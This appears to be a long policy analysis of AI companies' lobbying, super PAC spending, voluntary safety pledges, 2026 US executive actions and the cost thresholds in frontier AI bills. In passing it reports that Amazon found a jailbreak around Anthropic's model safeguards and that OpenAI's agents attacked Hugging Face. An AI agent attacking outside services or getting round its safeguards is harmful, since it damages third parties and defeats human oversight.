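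Meta again spent the most on lobbying among the big technology companies in the third quarter of 2026, at $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog group POGO, puts the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the second quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier.

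These totals depend on the counting method. POGO's percentages imply the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the companies' own reports add up to $4.42 million. POGO probably added the fees that outside lobbying firms report receiving from the same clients. Ithildin does this for OpenAI, which raises the company's total for late 2023 through 2025 from $5.0 million to $6.95 million. A company's own figure is already supposed to include what it pays outside firms, so adding the fees may count some of the money twice.

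Estimates for the whole industry are less reliable still. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that lobbying firms earned a record $37.2 million from AI work in the last quarter of 2025. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) used a later Bloomberg Government analysis, which put the total for the first quarter of 2026 at more than $53 million, up 36 percent from a year before. That implies about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025, which is above the supposed record, so the two analyses must have counted different things.

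### Comparing a company with itself

The totals are most useful for tracking one company over time. Anthropic spent $100,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2024 and almost twenty times as much in the second quarter of 2026. It had four in-house lobbyists in the third quarter of 2025, according to Legis1, and seven in early 2026. One of the new lobbyists had been President Biden's liaison to the Senate.

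Comparisons between companies are less useful, because Anthropic lobbies almost entirely about AI, while Meta's reported subjects also included children's online safety, privacy and energy. Quiver Quantitative (2026) quotes an earlier report that mentions encryption, political advertising and foreign taxes on digital services. Meta would have had to devote a third of its second-quarter spending to AI to match what Anthropic spent.

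Google's list is equally broad. Axios' *Meta outspends other tech giants in Q1 2025 lobbying* (2025) mentions online advertising, copyright, health records technology, cloud computing and antitrust. Microsoft's lobbying in early 2026 included education, tax, software patents and digital trade. Amazon's lobbying in 2025 included AI, content moderation, trade and privacy, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). A rise in any of these companies' lobbying spending could have nothing to do with AI.

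Anthropic's increases are easier to match with events. Its spending rose from $360,000 to more than $900,000 in the second quarter of 2025, when Congress was considering the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025) lists the AI provisions of that budget bill among Anthropic's subjects, along with export controls and competition with China. We know the company opposed the moratorium from Amodei's public statements, not from its lobbying report.

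The next big increase, from $840,000 to $1.56 million, came in early 2026, when Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. Anthropic (2026) listed the subjects of that dispute, including military procurement, supply chain risk and its acceptable use policy, in its report for the quarter. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, and its models went offline while it negotiated. Its lobbyists contacted the Commerce and Treasury departments that quarter, as well as Congress and the White House.

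Much of Anthropic's growth in lobbying coincided with threats to its own business, when a company with no interest in AI safety would also have hired more lobbyists. This doesn't count against Anthropic's sincerity, but it makes the rising total a poor measure of how hard the company has worked for regulation.

OpenAI's lobbying spending has grown more steadily, and the subjects it lobbies on have hardly changed. Its reports repeatedly list copyright. The company trains its models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, and Congress could make that more expensive, so it had at least as much reason to lobby on copyright as on any safety bill.

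### What the laboratories wanted from antitrust law

According to Gold's headline, AI laboratories lobbied on antitrust law in the third quarter of 2026. Google and Meta have fought government antitrust cases for years, but the subject is newer for companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. The timing suggests that one reason for the lobbying was Amodei's September plan for pacing AI development, which relied partly on agreements between rival developers.

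An agreement among competitors to hold back their products is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent. If three developers agreed to wait two months before training larger models, customers would get better models later, and a prosecutor could treat the agreement as a cartel whatever its purpose. Developers who wanted such an agreement would need an exemption, or at least a promise from officials not to sue.

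But the word "antitrust" in a lobbying report could also refer to a complaint about a larger rival or concern about an investigation of the company's own deals. Even a request for an antitrust exemption would not show a company's motive, since the company might want to coordinate on safety or to protect its lead.

### Lobbying is cheap

OpenAI had revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to a report by The Information that Inshorts' *OpenAI spent $3.7 billion in 1st quarter of 2026* (2026) summarizes. It spent $1.02 million on lobbying, or about 18 cents per $1,000 of revenue. Meta spent about 13 cents per $1,000 on 2025 revenue of about $200 billion, a slightly lower rate but a far larger total.

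Anthropic and OpenAI spend little on lobbying compared with what a law could cost them. Together they spent $5.75 million in the first half of 2026, less than the FRONTIER Act's maximum fine for a single day of defying a suspension order. Either could have spent ten times as much if it had thought more lobbyists would help, so the totals don't show how much a company would give up to get the policy it wants.

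Lobbying disclosures show little about why a company wants a policy. If Anthropic spent $500,000 urging Congress to require outside testing, its report would contain the same entry whether its leaders feared a catastrophe or wanted to burden a competitor.

### Committees that take sides

Election spending is larger than lobbying spending and easier to interpret. By April 2026, technology companies and their leaders had put more than $190 million into super PACs, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. In the first half of 2026, 11 large technology companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000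 per Day* (2026).

| Group | Who provides the money | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and other donors | Elect candidates who favour lighter regulation of AI |
| American Technology Excellence Project | Meta | Oppose state AI policies that Meta considers harmful |
| Meta's California committee | Meta | Elect state politicians friendly to technology companies |
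| Public First Action | Anthropic, among others | Back candidates who favour safety rules |
| AnthroPAC | Anthropic's employees | Give to candidates of both parties |

Meta's spending is the easiest to interpret because it comes from the company itself and matches its public arguments. Meta started the American Technology Excellence Project in September 2025 with "tens of millions" of dollars, Fast Company Middle East reports. Its vice-president for public policy, Brian Rice, cited a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" in the states. Meta has taken no known position on most of the recent state safety bills, but this spending makes its general view of state regulation clear. The spending may also deter legislators from introducing new bills if they expect to face a well-funded opponent at the next election.

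Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the gift as support for congressional candidates who want AI safety rules. On 21 July, Anthropic announced another $20 million, saying that "transparency alone is insufficient" given how fast models were improving. The $40 million total is about eleven times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year.

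Anthropic made its first gift in support of candidates who wanted more regulation while it was in a dispute with the Pentagon and Trump administration officials were calling it "woke". The gift could only have worsened its relations with the White House, so it is better evidence of commitment than an endorsement of SB 53. It still doesn't show whether Anthropic sincerely believed in regulation or wanted to bind competitors, since a company with either motive would want the same candidates to win. By September, Anthropic's lobbyists were circulating a draft bill weaker than the rules the company had asked for in public.

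Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates for Congress, so AnthroPAC relies on contributions from employees. Each can give up to $5,000 a year, and the committee donates to both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Many large corporations use similar committees mainly to stay on good terms with legislators, so AnthroPAC is weak evidence of Anthropic's position on regulation.

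The money is lopsided in favor of opponents of regulation. Leading the Future alone planned to spend $125 million in 2026. But Anthropic's $40 million is on the other side, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, is wrong when POGO quotes him as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

### Brockman's money and OpenAI's

Leading the Future is the hardest committee to connect to a company. Brockman donated to it as an individual, and in 2026 OpenAI endorsed the Illinois safety law and the FRONTIER Act, which a company that simply wanted less regulation would be unlikely to support.

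The committee's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who led the RAISE Act, when he ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Public First Action backed him. The choice of target is better evidence of motives than the result, because primary voters have many reasons for their choices, most of them unrelated to AI.

Bores had written the strict first version of the RAISE Act, which OpenAI pressed Governor Hochul to soften. Attacking him therefore suits a company that accepts mild state laws but wants to discourage stricter ones. Brockman may have acted entirely on his own views, and no public evidence shows that OpenAI directed the committee. But OpenAI could benefit from the attack without paying for it or defending it.

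Anthropic's position in that race is also a little awkward, because the group it funds was supporting the author of the act, and Anthropic's Jack Clark had criticized the same first version of it. The gift to Public First Action supported a general cause and left the choice of candidates to others.

In a California filing in January 2026, OpenAI (2026) also identified itself as a sponsor of a committee called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. The company itself, rather than an executive, sponsored the campaign, which was for a safety rule of some kind. Sponsoring a campaign lets a company influence the wording of the rule, so the filing is consistent with both real concern for children and a wish to prevent a stricter rule.

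### Influence that costs nothing to report

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences American policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies affect which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of the information that officials receive. Seven mentioned the industry's prestige, and seven its influence over the media.

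Only the second of these channels appears much in lobbying reports. If the experts were right, a company could spend little on lobbyists and still have a lot of influence, because officials would already see the subject in the company's terms. But the counts measure how often experts mentioned each channel, not how well it works. The interviews also took place before the industry started spending heavily on elections.

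The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too much. Critics of Altman and Amodei usually describe a different danger, a regulatory moat. Election spending fits the experts' fear better, since most of the known money has gone to groups that want fewer rules.

Newer research has mostly counted lobbyists and spending. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI issues. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026. Thirty-one of them worked at firms that represented at least two of the six companies. A lobbyist at such a firm could represent both a company that wants stricter export controls and one that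 wants to sell more chips.

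## Voluntary commitments in practice: who signed and what followed

Companies lobby and spend on elections to influence rules that others will write, but a pledge is a rule they have already accepted. Their conduct after signing shows how they behave when nobody can fine them for breaking a promise. If they keep the easy promises and neglect the demanding ones, they may prefer pledges because they can make that choice.

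### What the companies signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The seven companies promised to test models before release, partly through independent experts, and to share what they learned about risks. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run), help outsiders report weaknesses, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Other commitments were to publish their models' abilities and limits, study harms to society, and build AI for problems such as cancer. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

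Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July pledge applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. The companies also intended to follow it only until regulations on the same issues took effect.

In May 2024, sixteen companies made stricter commitments at a summit in Seoul. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to decide in advance which risks were intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Companies could change their approach later if they publicly explained why. The number of signatories eventually rose to twenty.

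| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code of practice, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Signed in July | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Signed in July | Signed | Refused |
| Cohere | Signed in September | Signed | Signed |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Did not sign | Signed | Signed one of three chapters |

### A voluntary code with a law behind it

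The EU code differs from the other pledges because a binding law, the AI Act, already covers the same subjects. Since 2 August 2025, the Act has imposed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models. Independent experts wrote the code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for makers of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show they obey the Act by following the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they showed it another way.

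A company that refuses to sign the code still has to obey the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that such a company must report its own measures and show how they satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with those in the code. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

Meta refused to sign the EU's AI code of practice in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and went far beyond the AI Act, Euronews (2025) reported. A company can consistently accept a law and object to measures that go beyond it, but Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty is harder to reconcile with the Commission's offer of more certainty to companies that sign.

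Meta had signed both earlier pledges, which no regulator enforced, but it refused to sign the EU code. The Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code, so a broken promise could have brought official attention. The refusal also fits the theory that companies make pledges to head off laws, since a signature could no longer prevent the EU's law, which had already passed. But refusing may bring Meta more scrutiny under the Act, so a wish to avoid oversight doesn't fully explain the decision.

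xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In a statement quoted in Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*, it said it supported AI safety but called the copyright provisions "an over-reach" and other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation". As in the United States, where Musk backed SB 1047 but xAI sued California over training data, the company accepted rules about extreme dangers more readily than rules about its data.

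### How well companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence only in what the 16 signatories had themselves published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

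OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83 percent. Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. Cohere scored 43, and Apple, which signed last, scored 13. The average was about 53 percent.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven, including Meta, scored zero, and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent, but the company scores it reports imply the lower figure.) By contrast, every company published its models' capabilities, which also serves as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned credit for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

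These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company may guard its weights well and say nothing about it for security reasons, and the companies never promised to publish proof, except on public reporting. The study also doesn't show whether companies changed anything because of the pledge. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the second group 45 percent, and the researchers suspect the first group's business practices already suited the commitments better.

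A good score didn't predict support for binding rules. OpenAI and Anthropic were only one indicator apart, yet during the period of the study OpenAI opposed SB 1047 while Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI's good score fits better with a company that was willing to do much of the work but wanted to keep control over it than with one that opposed laws because it wanted to break its promises.

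Companies did less well at keeping promises to give outsiders access to unreleased models. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that by late April 2024 three of the four had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access.

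The Seoul pledge had a deadline, so compliance is easier to check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had still not published their promised safety frameworks by November 2025. Those eight included all three Chinese signatories.

The other twelve frameworks scored poorly in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which rated them on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Some of the shortfall is natural in a young field, but a company that combined the best practices already in use across the frameworks would have scored 54 percent, 20 points more than Anthropic. The researchers found many commitments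 too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

There is less evidence on the EU code. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored developers' documentation of 39 models. The 18 models from companies that signed the code averaged 27.6, against 26.3 for the rest. Signatories gave more information about how people may use their models, while non-signatories gave more about training data and computing power. This is probably because more non-signatories release open-weight models, which are hard to publish without documentation. The comparison was made too soon after the code appeared to show much about its effect.

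### Companies that loosened their own policies

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI risk, graded nine developers in its *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity's survival.

*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so its grades are not neutral. But a pause is the most demanding commitment a developer can make, and the four companies otherwise disagree about regulation.

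The prisoner's dilemma predicts that a company won't keep a promise to stop alone, so Anthropic's decision to loosen its pledge doesn't clearly show whether it wants binding rules. The change weakened its claim to be willing to accept a disadvantage on its own, but a company that won't stop alone may still want a law that requires all companies to stop.

On 29 July, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including senior executives, had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Less than two weeks later, Zuckerberg published his essay warning that even a month's delay could endanger America's lead. A company's public position may therefore differ from the views of many of the people who build its models.

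### The order Trump would not sign in May

By spring 2026 several companies were giving federal testers access to their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public results and left out other frontier companies. After Anthropic announced in April how well its Mythos model could hack, the administration prepared an executive order to make the reviews more systematic. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new drugs.

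The draft was much milder than that comparison suggests. It invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before release, and it ruled out licensing. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony a few hours before, saying the order "interferes with our lead over China".

Accounts conflict over who changed Trump's mind. TechRound (2026) attributes the decision to last-minute calls from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI. Musk and Meta both denied having been the deciding factor, which does not rule out that they objected. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) names only Sacks, along with unspecified industry leaders. OpenAI supported the order.

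If TechRound is right, Musk and Zuckerberg opposed a voluntary review scheme. They may have worried that it would soon become compulsory in practice. Zuckerberg may also have objected to the delay, since he thinks a two-month lead is extremely valuable and a review would last 90 days. The evidence is too thin to say which objection mattered, or whether Zuckerberg raised either.

### Executive Order 14409

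Trump signed a revised version on 2 June, with the review period cut to 30 days. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints the text, which works in three steps:

1. Officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
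2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would count.
3. If it would, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners.

A developer can't tell from the public text whether its model is covered, because the threshold is secret. The test also concerns only cyberattacks, not biological weapons or loss of control. The NSA's role was a setback for OpenAI, whose blueprint, published the same day, proposed putting civilian scientists at CAISI in charge, as SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) describes. Later that month, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

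The order provides that nothing in its section on frontier models shall "authorize the creation of" a mandatory licensing requirement, which is weaker than the ban press reports often describe. Another clause leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, and a third gives companies no right to enforce the order in court. An agency that already had the power to restrict a model could therefore still use it.

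### Two interventions in a month

The Commerce Department did so ten days later, on 12 June, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which took both models off the market. According to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), relaying Politico's reporting, Amazon's chief executive had raised security concerns with the Treasury Secretary. Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way around the models' built-in safeguards. Industry and government had no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak was, and a source told Axios that one might have prevented the controls.

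On 26 June the administration let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies. Fable 5 was still blocked, and officials did not explain why. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 partners. It said the government had requested the limited release, and Altman called this "bad news". The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI launched the model the next day, 13 days later than planned.

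Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that Altman then called the experience "a very productive process" on television, while the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. The change in Altman's tone is a reason to discount executives' public statements while officials hold power over their next product.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review scheme is now voluntary "in name only". The think tank, a critic of the administration, reasons that OpenAI agreed to limit its launch after seeing what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. No public evidence shows that officials threatened OpenAI, but a company in its position would not have needed an explicit threat to agree.

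### Executives ask for a formal process

By late June, executives at frontier companies were telling Politico that the administration's improvised approach was doing more damage than anything Biden had proposed. One called it "a de facto European-style licensing regime". Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, said there was "a real need for a formal process" and that the industry was preparing a joint campaign for one.

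A company may prefer a stricter rule if it makes delays more predictable. Suppose a planned day of delay costs $1 million, because the company can schedule its marketing and next training run around it. An unplanned day costs $5 million, because customers have already built products on the model. A fixed 30-day review would then cost $30 million per model. If officials instead leave most models alone but withdraw one in four for 60 days, the average delay is 15 days per model, but the average cost is $75 million. The company would do better under the rule, even though it would wait twice as long on average.

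The request was narrower than a call for binding safety rules. Lekas would have accepted either an executive order or legislation, and a formal process could bind officials more tightly than companies. Dean Ball, who had proposed private certification of developers and was about to join OpenAI, called the government's concerns entirely legitimate but thought the government was probably overreacting.

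Companies were also afraid to complain. A policy adviser who works with the leading laboratories said the laboratories were "walking on eggshells" because lobbying too hard might provoke more export controls. Fear of officials could therefore be a stronger motive than public statements suggest.

### The framework nobody outside could read

The administration finished the framework required by the June order on time, at the start of August, and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft in late July. On 4 August officials briefed those three companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret,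 voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people familiar with the process. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but it defines neither of those terms clearly. Developers submit a nearly finished model, which stays in a high-security environment for up to 30 days. The companies at the meeting agreed to this arrangement, but smaller developers complained that the secrecy favours those companies.

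One reported term would limit employees' access to the model during the review, which seems to mean that a company's own staff could not use it freely. This could hurt the large companies more than the delay, because a laboratory that uses each model to help build the next would lose research time as well as sales. Zuckerberg's fear of a month's delay would then be more reasonable than if the review only postponed the release.

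The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. It may have given more predictability to the companies that had read it, but it was voluntary, its main terms were vague, and the administration could change it without telling the public.

### Whether the timing fits

If officials' unpredictability led companies to favor legislation, companies should have moved toward supporting it after 12 June 2026, and those that officials had restricted should have moved most.

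| Company | Position before 12 June | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed SB 53 in 2025; asked for federal blocking power in early June | Circulated a draft bill under which only a judge could block a model |
| OpenAI | Backed the Illinois audits; accepted compulsory federal tests but no blocking power | Endorsed the FRONTIER Act, which includes blocking power |
| Google | Wanted a national framework and voluntary testing in 2025 | Hassabis proposed reviews that could become conditions of sale |
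| Microsoft | Proposed a licensing regulator in 2023 | Complained about the lack of clear rules |
| Meta | Opposed state rules; Zuckerberg reportedly resisted the May order | Offered officials early access with no power to block |
| xAI | Agreed to federal testing; Musk reportedly resisted the May order | No known change |

Anthropic's general support for regulation began too early for this explanation to account for it. The company raised compulsory testing in March 2025, and Amodei's essay on blocking power appeared in the same week as Fable 5, so most likely before the controls. Anthropic was already in conflict with the government before June. The Pentagon had been in dispute with it since February, and in the spring the White House opposed its plan to give more organizations access to Mythos. But neither episode can explain what Anthropic requested in 2025. The events of the summer do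 help explain the blocking procedure in the leaked draft.

OpenAI published its blueprint ten days before the controls on Anthropic and had already supported the voluntary order, so the interventions didn't cause it to accept compulsory testing. They may have caused its larger concession in September, when it accepted blocking power by endorsing the FRONTIER Act. But OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, which could also have changed the company's mind or made opposition to blocking power harder to defend.

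The act's limits on officials are some evidence that the interventions motivated OpenAI's endorsement, because a company worried only about dangerous agents wouldn't have particularly needed those limits. But OpenAI also wanted the act's preemption clause, so we can't attribute its endorsement to one motive.

Google's and Microsoft's timing is less informative. Google published its plan for the FARO, an industry-funded regulator, in June, and the white paper probably took longer to prepare than the few weeks that had passed since the controls. Brad Smith's complaint came in July, after the interventions, but Microsoft had proposed a licensing regulator three years earlier, when nobody was restricting models.

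Meta and xAI faced no comparable restriction and, as the explanation predicts, did not move toward legislation. But Meta's older objections to regulation could explain its position equally well. Meta may also have less to fear from the August framework, which reportedly leaves out open-weight models.

OpenAI and Anthropic helped edit the August framework but still supported legislation. OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act the next month, and Anthropic was circulating its own bill. This suggests they wanted more than a predictable procedure. The June order gives developers no rights they can enforce in court, so a later official could ignore the framework, while both bills would limit what officials could do.

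## Who would bear the cost: size thresholds, compute ownership and open models

Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI often say that large companies like rules that small ones can't afford to follow. This charge is easier to test than most claims about motive, because every frontier AI bill sets numerical thresholds for the developers it covers, and a rule can't directly raise the costs of a rival it exempts.

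### Who the thresholds catch

Each text combines a test of training compute with a test of money.

| Text | Training compute | Size test for the heavier duties | Main duties it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in revenue the previous year | Published safety plan |
| RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in revenue the previous year | Safety plan and a share of the state's costs |
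| SB 315 (Illinois) | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in revenue the previous year | Safety plan, fees and, from 2028, a yearly audit |
| FRONTIER Act, lower tier | Over 10²⁶ | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over 36 months | Safety plan, yearly audit and registration fee |
| FRONTIER Act, upper tier | Over 10²⁶ | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, over 36 months | Outside assessment at least every six months |
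| Anthropic's Framework | Over 10²⁵ | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Outside evaluation and risk reports every six months |

The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department publish a list of registered developers. Until such a list exists, outsiders have to infer which companies are covered. Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies under the Illinois law. Google, Meta and xAI are almost certainly covered too. California and New York count the revenue of affiliates, so xAI's total includes that of SpaceX, which bought it. Microsoft and Amazon meet any financial threshold, but they are covered only if they have trained a model above 10²⁶ operations themselves, since selling another company's model doesn't count.

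The same companies would probably fall in the FRONTIER Act's upper tier. The lower tier could also include a well-funded laboratory with few customers, such as Mistral, if it trained a large enough model. The state laws cover foreign developers too, which could include Alibaba. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that these laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use.

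Cohere probably falls outside all of them. According to BetaKit's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst wants to build more Canadian, less Silicon Valley-centric*, the company has focused on smaller, custom models for businesses instead of the largest general ones.

A small company that trains a very large model has light duties under the state laws. In California it must publish a short report with each new model, listing details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, and it must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that the law should track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

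Under Anthropic's Framework, research spending alone would be enough to trigger the heavier duties, whereas the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act require revenue. A laboratory that spent $1.5 billion a year on research and sold nothing would therefore face those duties only under the Framework. Counting spending alone makes sense if the worry is danger, since a model can escape or leak before anyone sells it. It would also catch a secretive competitor, so it doesn't show whether the motive is safety or competitive advantage.

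### What compliance might cost

Good public estimates of these costs are hard to find, so the figures here are rough and rest on assumed staffing and prices. If a safety plan, model reports and incident reporting take ten full-time staff at $400,000 each, including overheads, they cost $4 million a year. A yearly audit might add $2 million. The FRONTIER Act's upper tier might also take 20 outside specialists at $500,000 each and ten more employees, at $400,000 each, to answer their questions, which would bring the total to $20 million a year.

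| Developer | Assumed yearly cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million in revenue, safety plan only | $4 million | 0.8% |
| $500 million in revenue, with a yearly audit | $6 million | 1.2% |
| OpenAI, at its early 2026 rate of about $23 billion a year | $20 million | 0.09% |
| Meta, with about $200 billion in 2025 | $20 million | 0.01% |

Even if these numbers are wrong by a factor of three, a company that has just passed $500 million would notice the cost but would be unlikely to stop growing to avoid it. The cost is also not large compared with the cost of the model. A chip like Nvidia's H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice, so 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, one training run costs roughly $140 million, before salaries and failed experiments.

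These estimates leave out delay, which could cost far more than paperwork. But none of the three state laws makes a developer wait for approval, and the FRONTIER Act's suspension power applies only to an imminent danger.

The table also counts against the usual version of the charge, that the largest companies use safety law to hold back younger rivals. If fixed costs protected anyone, they would protect Google and Meta, whose revenue comes mostly from advertising, against Anthropic and OpenAI. We would therefore expect Google and Meta to be more enthusiastic about such laws, but Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act, while Meta has spent money fighting state rules.

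The FRONTIER Act's lower tier is the best case for a moat around large companies, but even there a $6 million compliance bill would be less than 2 percent of a start-up's budget. A start-up could qualify with $50 million in revenue over three years, or about $17 million a year, and the bill would then take 36 percent of its sales. But to qualify it must also be spending at least $333 million a year on AI, most of which its investors already fund.

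New York and Illinois also charge developers for the regulator. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to cover the running costs of the new state office "in pro rata shares", but the clause doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. If the office cost $10 million a year and ten developers split it equally, each would pay $1 million, which is negligible for Google and 0.2 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold. If the state divided the cost by revenue, Google would pay most of it.

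### How an exempt company could still lose

Ball's warning that a fixed threshold will catch more firms over time applies well to compute. Only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ operations in mid-2026, but Crowell & Moring cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the price of computing halves every two years, the $140 million training run would cost $35 million after four years.

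Most of those models will come from companies below the revenue line or companies already covered, so the number of developers with heavy duties should grow more slowly. Inflation also lowers the line. At 3 percent a year, $500 million in ten years will be worth about $370 million in today's money.

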